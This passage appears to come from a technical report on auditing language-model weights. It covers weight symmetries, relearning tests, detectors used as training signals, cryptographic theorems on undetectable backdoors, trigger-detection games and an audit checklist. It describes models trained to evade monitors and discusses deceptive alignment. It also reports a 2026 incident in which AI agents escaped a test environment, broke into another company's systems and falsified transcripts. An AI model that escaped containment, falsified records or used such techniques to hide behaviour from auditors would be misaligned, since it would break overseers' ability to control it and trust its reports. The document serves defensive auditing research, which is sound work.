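Large steps and noisy gradients also tend to push pairs towards balance. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments by Kunin and colleagues in which the imbalance shrank exponentially at large learning rates.

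Ordinary training can make the query and key matrices drift apart in size. Kim trained three small models for 30,000 steps and found that the query-key size ratio in the most unbalanced layer grew by a factor of about 1.15 to 1.22. In the public model Pythia 410M, the two matrices were nearly equal in size at the start of training but differed by a factor of about 6 in some deep layers by the end. In Pythia 1B, they stayed within about 4% of each other. The functions of these models also changed during training, so the drift was not purely movement along a symmetry. Still, an auditor who reuses a probe on query vectors from one checkpoint at a much later one should rescale the query and key matrices first.

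### Descendants of one base model

The conserved quantities are of little use for the residual stream, where the main symmetries are rotations and reorderings, so the evidence there comes from comparing real checkpoints. Sweeney found that nearly all coordinates keep their index and sign in ordinary descendants of a base model. The lowest rate, 96.2%, was between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version. The rate was 100% between the same base model and its instruction-tuned version, and also for versions of TinyLlama trained further on code, mathematics or Chinese.

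Even the missing 3.8% may be matching errors. The fit for the mathematics model gave 29 coordinates a negative sign on one set of texts, but none of those signs stayed negative across four sets.

Tools that depend on coordinates also transferred without adjustment, though not always well. A LoRA adapter trained on the mathematics model to classify film reviews raised the base model's accuracy from 0.549 to 0.844, but one trained on the base model raised the mathematics model's accuracy only from 0.630 to 0.654. Refitting the coordinates improved neither result by more than 0.001, so a change of coordinates does not explain the poor transfer. A transferred tool can fail on a fine-tuned model that nobody has tampered with, because the model has learned something new.

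Sweeney also found that coordinates can identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B descends from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and all of its coordinates matched that model's at the same positions. The matching share was 0.915 for a sibling, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and 0.002 for Qwen2-1.5B, which comes from a separate training run.

If a supplier's fine-tune matches its supposed base model at almost no positions, an auditor can infer that either the fine-tune has a different parent or somebody has changed its coordinates. The fingerprints based on singular values can help tell which.

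### When tracking fails and the coordinates have not moved

A matching algorithm can report a change that never happened. In the fine-tuning runs with relabeled coordinates, Sweeney relabeled them only once, before training. Matching right after the relabeling recovered every coordinate in all 18 pairs of runs, and the same map was still 100% correct at the end, after 1,500 steps.

The poor results came from re-estimating the map during training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 6,728 of 6,750 matches between successive checkpoints were perfect. In the Llama-3.2-1B run that two bad matches ruined, 728 of 750 were perfect. The match between steps 308 and 310 misplaced 1,901 of the 2,048 coordinates, and the one between steps 314 and 316 misplaced 2,017.

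An auditor who sees nearly every coordinate move within two training steps should suspect an error in the matching before suspecting the developer. The auditor can settle this quickly by comparing the stored weights from before and after those steps. Two ordinary fine-tuning steps change each weight very little, while a real reordering of the residual stream would replace most entries of most matrices with quite different values. If the developer knows the coordinates at the start of training, it is best to keep that map and investigate any later fit that disagrees with it.

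### Equivalent weights that train differently

Symmetries also affect training, because two models that give identical outputs can diverge when someone trains both on the same data.

Multiplying A by c and dividing B by c makes A's gradient c times smaller and B's gradient c times larger. With plain gradient descent, A then changes c² times less relative to its size, and B changes c² times more. Adam cancels the change in gradient size, so both matrices receive the same updates as before. But A is now c times larger, so its update would also need to be c times larger for the model to stay equivalent to the original.

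In October 2026 Kim proved that this problem affects all the standard optimizers. Suppose an optimizer updates each matrix using only that matrix's own history of gradients x, through some rule Ψ(x). For two equivalent models to stay equivalent, the rule must satisfy

Ψ(x/c) = c·Ψ(x)

Smaller gradients would have to produce larger updates. Under plain gradient descent, they produce smaller ones, and under Adam and the sign-based optimizer Lion, the updates stay the same or shrink. Weight decay does not remove the mismatch. Kim gives examples of update rules that would work, such as multiplying each matrix's gradient by the squared size of its partner's gradient, but none is in standard use.

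The theorem concerns rescaling. For relabeling and sign flips, Sweeney points out that AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay, updates the original and changed copies in matching ways, apart from rounding. This follows from the algebra, and Sweeney did not test it by resuming training. Under a general rotation, plain gradient descent keeps the copies equivalent, but Adam does not, because it scales the update to each coordinate separately.

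Rescaling can have a large effect on later training. Kim trained a 123.8-million-parameter model for 10,000 steps, reset the optimizer, and rescaled matrix pairs in a copy, with larger factors in deeper layers. The rescaling changed the copy's validation loss by less than 0.0001. After 5,000 more steps, the original had a perplexity of 20.84 and the copy had 24.62. Kim rebalanced the pairs in another copy at the restart and every 50 steps afterwards, and that copy reached 20.85.

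These edits were extreme, and the imbalance that arises in ordinary training seems to matter much less. Regularly rebalancing an unedited 101-million-parameter model raised its final perplexity by only 0.025.

Rebalancing the weights once, before training, is enough to remove the difference between two rescaled copies. Kim fine-tuned the public GPT-2 774M and a copy with its query matrices divided by 8 and its key matrices multiplied by 8. When both started from balanced weights and a fresh optimizer, their predictions all agreed throughout training. Without balancing, the edited copy's top choice of next token differed from that of the balanced models in 7.3% of cases after 200 steps.

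### Audits that fine-tune the model

Some audits train the model as a test. If a developer says it has removed a dangerous ability, an auditor can fine-tune the model and count the steps until the ability returns. The more steps this takes, the stronger the evidence that the ability was removed rather than hidden.

The number of training steps needed to learn a task can differ between models that compute the same function. Suppose a model outputs a·b·x and should learn to output x, where x is 1 or −1. The settings a = 0, b = 1 and a = 0, b = 0.1 are equivalent under rescaling, and both always output zero. One gradient step of size 1 changes a to 1 in the first model, which solves the task. A step of the same size changes a to only 0.1 in the second, so the model outputs 0.01x.

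In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in real networks. Six equivalent versions of Pythia-14M took between 865 and 1,825 steps to learn the same 128 random associations from the same examples in the same order. The researchers also removed two news topics from a small BERT model. One version of that model took 280 steps to relearn them, and an equivalent version took 25.

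Both experiments used a single random seed. The BERT comparison used the best of three learning rates for each version, which makes it fairer, but both versions did best at the highest rate, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap. With two public models of 6.9 billion parameters, the choice among equivalent weights alone changed which model seemed more resistant to relearning.

Rosati and colleagues conclude from this that if a measurement is the same for all equivalent versions of a model, any guarantee of slow relearning based on it has to hold for the version that relearns fastest. Showing that the model's outputs or activations contain no trace of a topic therefore cannot guarantee slow relearning by itself.

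Fast relearning is ambiguous too, because a model can learn a topic quickly if its general features suit the task. The scrubbed BERT models took 252 steps on average to relearn the two topics, while pretrained models that never had the news training took only 75. An auditor therefore needs a control model that never had the ability.

For a relearning test, the auditor should put the model and its control into the same canonical form, start with a fresh optimizer and try a wide range of learning rates. Any sign flips that the canonical form leaves open should not matter much, given how AdamW handles them. The range of learning rates matters because, in another of Rosati and colleagues' experiments, shrinking a frozen matrix to 2% of its size raised the median relearning time from 1 step to 306, an effect that a larger learning rate would have cancelled exactly.

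Freezing part of the model can also help. If the auditor freezes the query and key matrices, a rescaling between them does not affect the gradients of the weights the auditor trains. Changes that involve the trained weights can still affect the result.

The same caution applies to tools that an auditor re-fits by fine-tuning, such as an introspection adapter. The guarantees for re-fitted probes assume that the auditor finds the best probe. Training an adapter for a fixed number of steps may not find the best adapter, so one trained on rescaled weights could be worse even though the model computes the same function. Balancing the weights first removes this source of error.

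### Detectors as a training signal

Conservation of C depends on the loss using only the model's outputs. Suppose a developer adds a penalty for high scores on a fixed probe of the value vectors. Inserting S and S⁻¹ between W_V and W_O can change the probe's score, so the total loss is no longer constant along the symmetry. Training can then lower the score partly by changing the coordinates of the value vectors, which doesn't change what the model does.

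Re-fitting the probe during training reduces that pressure, but the model can still come to represent the concept in a way the probe does not read. A falling score may mean that there is less of the unwanted behaviour or that the probe has stopped working, and the developer cannot tell which from the score alone. The second outcome is possible, because McGuinness and colleagues' models learned to evade monitors.

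A developer can also select for low detector scores without passing any gradient through the detector, for example by training twenty versions of a model and releasing the one that triggers the fewest alarms. An auditor should therefore ask whether anyone used the detector to reward the model, filter its training data or choose between checkpoints. The detector's results are stronger evidence if it played no part in these decisions.

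It is much less clear whether a model would do this unprompted. McGuinness and colleagues deliberately trained for evasion, so their result does not show that a model would develop it in ordinary training.

A model can influence its own training through its outputs, for example in reinforcement learning, where they become training data. But under gradient flow C stays constant whatever the data, so a model could not use its outputs to change coordinates by rescaling its matrix pairs. This argument is weaker for Adam, which makes C drift in a way that depends on the data. Neither Kim's nor Sweeney's experiments involve a model trying to exploit that drift.

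The argument does not rule out rewritten computation, because C does not stop training from replacing one way of computing an answer with another. To show that a model makes such a change on its own, researchers would need a training run in which no detector influenced the loss, the data or the choice of checkpoint. In that run, a freshly fitted probe would have to lose accuracy while the behaviour it detects continued. Because representations also change during ordinary training, researchers would need a comparison run in which hiding anything would serve no purpose.

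## Knowing what no inspection of weights can settle

For some networks, an auditor who has the weights cannot find out what somebody did to them, however hard the auditor works. The remedies so far all depend on the auditor being able to do this. A builder can give a network a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Cryptographers have proved, under assumptions about which problems computers cannot solve quickly, that a backdoor can be hidden so well that no practical examination of the finished weights will find it.

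Some of these proofs rely on program obfuscation, which is the extreme case of rewriting a computation. The rewritten program does the same thing as the original, but nobody can understand how.

### What an obfuscator can promise

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the full version of a 2001 paper, starts with the strongest guarantee one could want from obfuscation, the "virtual black box" property. Anything someone can efficiently work out from the obfuscated program, they could also work out just by running it on inputs of their choice. If this held for a neural network, an auditor could learn nothing from the weights that they couldn't learn by running the network, and white-box audits would be pointless.

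They proved that no obfuscator can keep this promise for every program. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), they built a family of programs whose source code can be quickly reconstructed by anyone who holds an efficient program that computes the same function, however scrambled. Someone who can only query the program has almost no chance of reconstructing it. The proof uses the fact that someone who holds a program can feed it to another program as input, which is impossible with query access alone.

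This is only a small comfort to an auditor, because Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived, and it doesn't settle whether a builder of some other program could hide the one thing the auditor is looking for.

Indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, makes a weaker promise. Take two programs, C₀ and C₁, that have the same size and give the same output for every input. Somebody obfuscates one of them. The result still computes exactly the same function, but no efficient algorithm can tell which program it came from. Formally, for every algorithm A that runs in polynomial time and answers 0 or 1,

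|Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1]| is negligible

Negligible means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the builder raises a security setting.

Suppose one program computes (x + 1)² and another computes x² + 2x + 1, and both are padded to the same length. An observer who runs the obfuscated version of one can learn that it squares x + 1, but cannot find out which formula the programmer wrote. iO hides only what can differ between programs that compute the same function, so the obfuscated program still reveals any fact that every program for that function reveals.

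Like obfuscation, but on a smaller scale, putting an attention head's weights into canonical form removes all trace of their original coordinates. An auditor can still compare two canonical forms and see that they match, whereas two obfuscated copies of one program will generally look different because obfuscation is randomized.

Whether iO exists depends on unproven assumptions. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build it from four of them. Two concern systems of linear equations that are easy to solve until someone adds errors to the answers. In a later survey, they need only three assumptions. They also note that many of the new assumptions behind earlier mathematical approaches turned out to be false.

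### The theorems about neural networks

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but these don't contain the changes that trigger the backdoor.

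Their most general theorem covers every classifier. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, even with access to the weights. Someone with the weights may still be able to see that the network contains a backdoor, because the construction is not designed to hide it.

Their other theorems show that the backdoor's existence can also be hidden, but they cover only networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random numbers. The firm can run the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Even an auditor who has the finished weights and the training data cannot tell the resulting network from one trained honestly.

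*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) removes the restriction to one hidden layer by assuming that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release, to protect trade secrets and private training data. Nobody can then efficiently tell an honest obfuscated network from a backdoored one.

| Theorem | What it hides | From whom | Assumption |
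|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any classifier | The inputs on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ | Anyone without the key | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, one hidden layer of random cosine features | Whether there is a backdoor | Anyone with the weights and training data | Finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard |
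| Goldwasser and colleagues, one hidden layer of random ReLU features | Whether there is a backdoor | Anyone with the weights and training data | Sparse PCA, finding a few coordinates that share an unusual pattern of variation, is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, any network obfuscated after training | Whether there is a backdoor | Anyone with the weights and architecture | One-way functions and iO exist |

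### Why holding all the weights does not help

In the last three theorems, the algorithm A receives the complete network, so it can multiply the weight matrices, run the network on any input, record every activation, fit probes, or train an SAE. All the remedies in earlier sections, from canonical forms to CANON's search for cancelling neurons, are efficient algorithms of this kind.

Suppose an audit flagged 60% of backdoored networks and 5% of honest ones. The proof would turn this audit, with its gap of 0.55 between the two probabilities, into an efficient algorithm for the problem that the theorem assumes is hard. If that assumption is true, an audit must flag practically the same share of honest networks as backdoored ones.

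The proof for the obfuscated networks needs a one-way function as well as iO. The iO guarantee covers only networks that compute the same function, and a backdoored network differs from the honest one on the triggers. The one-way function makes that difference infeasible to find.

An auditor can reject both kinds of network or use information that is not in the weights. More computing time helps only if it is enough to break the cryptography.

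### How much of this applies to a delivered model

These theorems are about what a skilled builder could do deliberately. They do not imply that ordinary networks contain hidden backdoors, or that a typical dishonest supplier would manage to build one.

The theorems about random features are far from current practice, because developers normally train every layer of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call this part of their work a proof of concept, and they leave open whether the backdoor could survive further training. They also proved that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer and a constant factor more weights, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it. A relearning test on such a network would wrongly suggest perfect resistance to relearning, so the auditor should check the gradients first. A gradient of exactly zero for every loss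 is very suspicious.

The theorem about obfuscated networks applies more broadly, but it compares obfuscated networks only with each other, so it does not guarantee that they will look like ordinary trained models. To obfuscate a network, a developer converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A clinic that ordered a fine-tuned Llama model could see from the architecture that it had received a different kind of network. If obfuscation became normal commercial practice, though, the clinic would have no reason to be surprised by the difference.

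Kalavasis and colleagues say only that obfuscation takes polynomial time, which can still be enormous. Multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers takes roughly 1,500 logic gates, and a model with 70 billion parameters performs about one multiplication per parameter for each token, so its circuit would have around 100 trillion gates before obfuscation. If the number of steps needed to obfuscate it were only the square of the number of gates, obfuscation would take 10²⁸ steps, or about 300,000 years on a chip that performs a thousand trillion steps per second. The true exponent could be higher, so obfuscation is not currently a realistic way to deliver a large language model.

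The builder's level of access also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence a model only through its training labels. They can install a backdoor only if the training procedure can learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule as well.

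Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the backdoor's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together. When the rule was cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

This result helps a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, although the company may not know which of a customer's examples are triggers. It does not protect the clinic, because it does not cover direct edits to the weights or tampering with the random numbers used in training. It also does not cover training inputs that the attacker has tailored to the hidden rule. Having the weights does not by itself give the defender examples of triggers.

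### When a defender can recognize a trigger

An auditor who cannot find a backdoor in a model may still be able to notice when an input activates it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a function f* that differs from f at x* and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
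4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must tell which. The defender can read the full description of the function.

Choosing the trigger at random gives the defender a chance. If attackers could choose their own triggers, f and f* could swap roles, and nothing would distinguish the original.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best probability of winning is 1 minus a constant times d·ε, or one half, whichever is larger. Here ε is the fraction of inputs the attacker has changed, and d is the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

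The defender's winning strategy is to test the input without looking for the backdoor. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from that sample and uses it to predict the output for the input in question. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the input is probably a trigger. The samples must be small enough to miss all the changed inputs most of the time. If one input in 100,000 has changed, a sample of 20,000 misses them all about 82% of the time.

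The defender also has to finish in a reasonable time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing on the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Large enough neural networks can imitate these circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence of this kind can work for every network.

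In some cases between these extremes, reading the internals works better than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If the inputs are random bits, a leaf that takes 20 tests to reach receives about one input in a million. Suppose the attacker may change the output on at most one input in a trillion. The trigger's paths through the original and altered trees must then include at least 40 tests in total, since otherwise too many other inputs would follow the same two paths and change as well. So at least one of the paths has 20 or more tests. If the original has 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of inputs reach a leaf that deep, so the long path is almost certainly in the altered tree, where the defender can detect it just by counting the tests.

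Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function reached its answer, and they have few other examples. Thomas Read found a logical formula in which a trigger produces no unusual pattern at any gate, although the trigger is detectable in an equivalent version of the formula. An auditor may therefore need to rewrite a function before its internals become informative, as with changes of coordinates in a transformer.

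Their interest in backdoors comes from deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates when it sees signs of training and behaves differently otherwise. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They are also wary of defences that learn a new function, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model.

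### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that does not involve checking whether a model has a backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The starting point is an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 10 but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find 7 + 5, the user picks a random number u, say 6, and asks for 7 + 6, which is 3, and 5 − 6, which is 9. The user then asks for 3 + 9 and gets 2, the right answer. The chance that any of the three replies is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The method works even if the program's answer to 7 + 5 is wrong, because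 the user rarely asks that question.

The same idea works for a model that predicts a quantity, provided the true relationship is close to linear. Suppose the true relationship is y = 3x + 1 and somebody has corrupted the model's answer only at x = 5. The user asks about x = 2 and x = 8, gets 7 and 25, and draws a straight line between the two points, which gives the correct value of 16 at x = 5. With many input variables, the user picks points on a line through the input in question so that each point looks like an ordinary random input. Taking the median of the estimates from several lines protects against the occasional bad answer.

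This needs no new training data, and the number of questions does not grow with the number of input variables, n. However, the basic method magnifies errors by a factor proportional to n. With 1,000 variables, the model must be accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs to keep the final error to at most 1. A refined version magnifies errors less and prevents the builder from pushing predictions up or down on average, but it assumes the noise in the true labels is harmless. For polynomials, the magnification grows very quickly with the degree.

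Goldwasser and colleagues can produce an entire clean model for yes-or-no tasks whose true labels are close to a combination of a few strong parity patterns. A parity pattern depends on whether an even or odd number of chosen inputs are switched on. Tasks whose labels follow a shallow decision tree are one example.

Their guarantee resembles a canonical form, but it also covers models that compute different functions. The defender aims for practically the same result whichever accurate model the builder supplies. The method uses only the model's outputs, so no function-preserving change to the weights can affect it.

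The guarantee has two conditions. The model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest random sample. The true answers must also have the right mathematical form, with inputs spread uniformly over a known range, and the user generally has to assume this. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some kinds of task, no such method can beat training a new model. If the correct answers form a random lookup table, for example, knowing some of them does not help with the rest.

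Prompts to a language model are not uniformly distributed, and there is no reason to think that good replies follow a low-degree polynomial. The method therefore suits a narrow prediction task better than a chatbot. It also doesn't answer the audit question, because the user gets safer predictions without learning whether the supplier was dishonest.

### Secrets that ordinary training can hide

Barak and colleagues remark that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs". The same may be true of neural networks. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained small MLPs to recognize 16 secret bit strings and then tried to recover the strings from the finished networks. They trained the networks with ordinary gradient descent, without cryptography or deliberate obfuscation.

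The secret strings were easier to recover when the wrong examples used in training were random strings, and harder when many were near-misses, which are secret strings with a few bits flipped. The researchers searched for the secrets mainly by starting from some string and changing one or two bits at a time to raise the network's score. Training on near-misses makes this difficult because a string that is almost right no longer scores much higher than one that is completely wrong.

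The table shows the average number of secrets, out of 16, that the best search method recovered.

| Activation function | One hidden layer, near-misses | Two layers, near-misses | Three layers, near-misses | Three layers, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.0 | 4.25 | 2.0 | 14.5 |
| Squared ReLU | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 14.5 |
| Bilinear | 12.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 12.0 |
| SwiGLU | 16.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 9.5 |

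Trying random strings with the same computing budget would have found about 0.3 secrets, so the search was almost useless against several of the deeper networks. These networks had still learned their task perfectly, since no other string scored as high as a secret.

The researchers also trained a transformer to read the secrets directly from the weights. They used 7,680 three-layer networks with 64-bit secrets and tested the transformer on networks it had not seen. It recovered 1.82 of 16 secrets with 16 guesses and 3.28 with 1,024 guesses. The best search, which started from strings suggested by the first layer's weights, recovered 1.68. For three-layer networks with 34-bit secrets, the transformer recovered only 0.04 even with 1,024 guesses. The training data included reordered and rescaled copies of the networks, so an unfamiliar order of neurons is unlikely to explain the failures.

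This is weaker evidence than a theorem, since a better method might later recover the strings. The secrets were also arbitrary, whereas a real trigger may be a meaningful phrase that an auditor could guess. Still, hiding these strings required only depth and a sensible choice of training examples, both common in ordinary machine learning. An auditor with the training data could have looked the strings up.

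## Setting requirements for an audit that withstands changed weights

An auditor should obtain the training records along with the model, because some questions can be answered from the training data but not from the weights. The table lists this step and the remedies for changed weights in the order to carry them out.

| Step | What it protects against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the exact weights with a cryptographic hash | Someone replacing the model during or after the audit | Minutes |
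| 2. Obtain the base model, intermediate checkpoints and training records | A false account of the model's origin, and secrets that only the data would reveal | Up to about 100 terabytes of storage, and the developer's consent |
| 3. Put the weights in canonical form or match them to the base model | Changes of coordinates that break carried-over tools | Little computing, but careful engineering for each architecture |
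| 4. Re-fit every tool | Changes of coordinates that step 3 missed | Minutes for a probe, hundreds of fine-tunes for an introspection adapter |
| 5. Repeat the readings on randomly transformed copies | Tools that still depend on the coordinates | At least one extra run of the tool per copy |
| 6. Test the tools on models with planted behaviours and on clean controls | Missed behaviours and false alarms | Dozens to hundreds of fine-tuned models |
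| 7. Compare the readings with behavioural tests | Readings that have nothing to do with what the model does | Many queries to the model |
| 8. Report the trust boundary | Readers applying the result where it does not hold | A page of writing, and often a negotiation over confidential details |

An auditor who cannot do every step should still do the first and the last. Without them, nobody can tell later which model the audit covered or whom the auditor had to trust.

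### Securing the weights and their history

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string (64 characters for the common SHA-256). Changing one weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same string. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and a server can hash that in a few minutes. The auditor should also hash the configuration, the tokenizer and the code that runs the model, since these affect the outputs.

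A hash identifies a specific file rather than the function the network computes. If a developer submits the full-precision model and then deploys a four-bit version, the hashes differ and the audit does not automatically cover the deployed model. If the weights never leave the developer's servers, the auditor also needs a way to confirm that the hash belongs to the model answering the queries.

An audit also requires someone to keep a copy of the model's weights. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an outside investigation of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said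 was unavailable to its own researchers too. METR judged that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Examining the model's activations would have given the investigators evidence that did not depend on those transcripts. That evidence might not have been enough, since most existing techniques struggle with long agent tasks, according to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Henry quotes.

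Saving intermediate checkpoints takes the most storage. In Sweeney's hardest matching test, recovering the coordinates after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning relied on 750 saved checkpoints. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that many checkpoints would take about 105 terabytes. If the developer fine-tunes with a rank-16 LoRA adapter, each checkpoint takes about 0.4 gigabytes, so all 750 fit in roughly 310 gigabytes.

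With the data, random seeds and optimizer settings, an auditor can restart training from one checkpoint and check whether it produces the next. The match will be approximate, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. Repeating a few intervals at random is unlikely to catch a single edit. If somebody altered the weights in one of 750 intervals between checkpoints, repeating five at random has a 0.7% chance of including it. Measuring how far the weights moved in every interval, then repeating those with the largest moves first, is a better approach. An edit no larger than an ordinary training step could still escape this check.

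The training records should also show whether the audit tools played any part in training.

### Reading the weights and repeating the reading

Step 3 is necessary even for some tools that require no training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each MLP neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, which helps an auditor find hidden behaviours without labelled examples or an SAE. But this comparison makes sense only if each neuron has the same number in both models, so an auditor who receives weights from a stranger has to match the neurons first.

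An auditor who plans to run a tool on canonical weights should also fit it on canonical weights. Cha and colleagues point out that converting the weights only when the tool is in use gives it a kind of input it was not fitted on.

When re-fitting a tool, the auditor should choose the layer, penalty and threshold before looking at the model under audit. Otherwise, the auditor can try many settings, and each one adds to the chance of a false alarm. If each of 20 independent settings has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

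Step 5 needs extra care with tools that write text, because their answers vary even when the weights stay the same. Suppose a tool reports a behaviour in half of its answers about the original model and in all of its answers about a transformed copy. Two answers about the original disagree half the time, and so do an answer about the original and an answer about the copy. Subtracting the first disagreement rate from the second gives zero, even though the tool's answers have changed a great deal.

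Cha and colleagues solve this by repeating the tool on both versions. If D(p,q) is the chance that an answer about the original disagrees with an answer about the copy, and D(p,p) and D(q,q) are the chances of disagreement within each version, the right quantity is

S = D(p,q) − ½·[D(p,p) + D(q,q)]

In the example, S is 0.5 − ½·(0.5 + 0) = 0.25. S equals half the squared distance between the two lists of answer probabilities, so it is zero only when the lists are the same. An estimate of S requires at least two answers from each version.

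The auditor should run these comparisons at high numerical precision. Cha and colleagues found that 16-bit arithmetic could substantially change the outputs of transformed image networks, and a tool that is sensitive to rounding may appear to depend on the coordinates.

### How much thirty successes prove

Suppose an auditor plants a behaviour in each of 30 models, applies a random symmetry to every one, and the tool finds the behaviour all 30 times. If the tool's true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

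(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the tool misses at most about 9.5% of such models. To lower that bound to 1%, the auditor would need to test n models without a miss, where 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Since ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, n must be at least 299.

| Models tested | Misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
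| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |

The calculation assumes independent trials. Cha and colleagues count each original image as one trial, however many transformed networks represent it, and an auditor should likewise count each original planted model once. If the 30 models are ten transformed copies of each of three originals, the auditor has only three trials, and the bound on the miss rate for new behaviours is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%.

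The same calculation applies to clean models. Suppose the tool also raises no alarm on 30 clean models, so its false alarm rate is at most 9.5%. If 100 of 10,000 delivered models hide something, a tool with the lowest detection rate and highest false alarm rate within these limits would find about 90 of the 100 and raise about 940 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct. That may be acceptable for choosing which models to investigate further, but not for accusing a supplier.

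The 9.5% and 1% figures are averages over models that the auditor drew at random, so they don't cover an adversary who adapts and chooses which model to deliver. A tool that fails on one transformed copy in 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing all 299 random tests, but an adversary can deliver that copy every time.

Running more random trials is a slow way to guard against an adversary who chooses the weights. A proof is better when there is one. If a canonical form maps all weights related by a symmetry to the same weights, an adversary gains nothing by choosing among them. There is no such proof for changes that rewrite the network's computation, so the auditor should ask a second team that knows the interpretability tool to try to defeat it. If that team fails, the result applies only to the methods it tried.

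### Tools that are robust by design

An auditor can also build a tool that depends less on coordinates. The simplest way is to train it on randomly transformed copies of the models in its training set. Cha and colleagues did this with a reader that identified which of six shapes a small network stored. Reordering and rescaling the neurons had lowered its accuracy from 96.7% to 20.0%. After training on transformed copies, it scored 100% on the original networks and 95.0% on transformed ones.

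The method worked less well on networks that stored photographs. Shifting the biases by one period, which leaves the stored image unchanged, no longer reduced the reader's accuracy but still changed 18.0% of its predictions. Shifting them by three periods changed 43.5%.

Another way is to build the symmetry into the tool's architecture, but this works only for the symmetries the designer includes. The shape reader that fell to 20.0% already ignored the order of the neurons, but not their scale. In the photograph test, Cha and colleagues made a reader ignore whole-period shifts. Those shifts then changed none of its predictions, but sign flips still changed 19.1% of them. A version that ignored both kept every prediction the same. Its accuracy was 28.7%, against 30.0% for the unprotected reader, a difference small enough to be chance.

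The third way is to give the tool only invariant quantities, such as the dot products between activation vectors. But a tool may be unable to use these quantities well. Cha and colleagues trained a reader of handwritten digits on canonical hidden activations together with the outgoing weights and bias, which were enough to calculate the stored image exactly. The reader reached 38.7% accuracy, compared with 81.5% when they calculated the image first and gave it to the reader.

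Averaging a finished tool's readings over many transformed copies of a network does not replace designing the tool to withstand those transformations. For one digit reader based on weight statistics, averaging lowered accuracy from 31.6% to 12.9%, where guessing would give 10%.

Introspection adapters have an additional problem. An adapter adds a fixed correction D to a matrix that reads the residual stream, so it contributes h·D for a residual vector h. After a rotation G, the same adapter contributes h·G·D. These are equal for every h and every rotation only if

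G·D = D for every G

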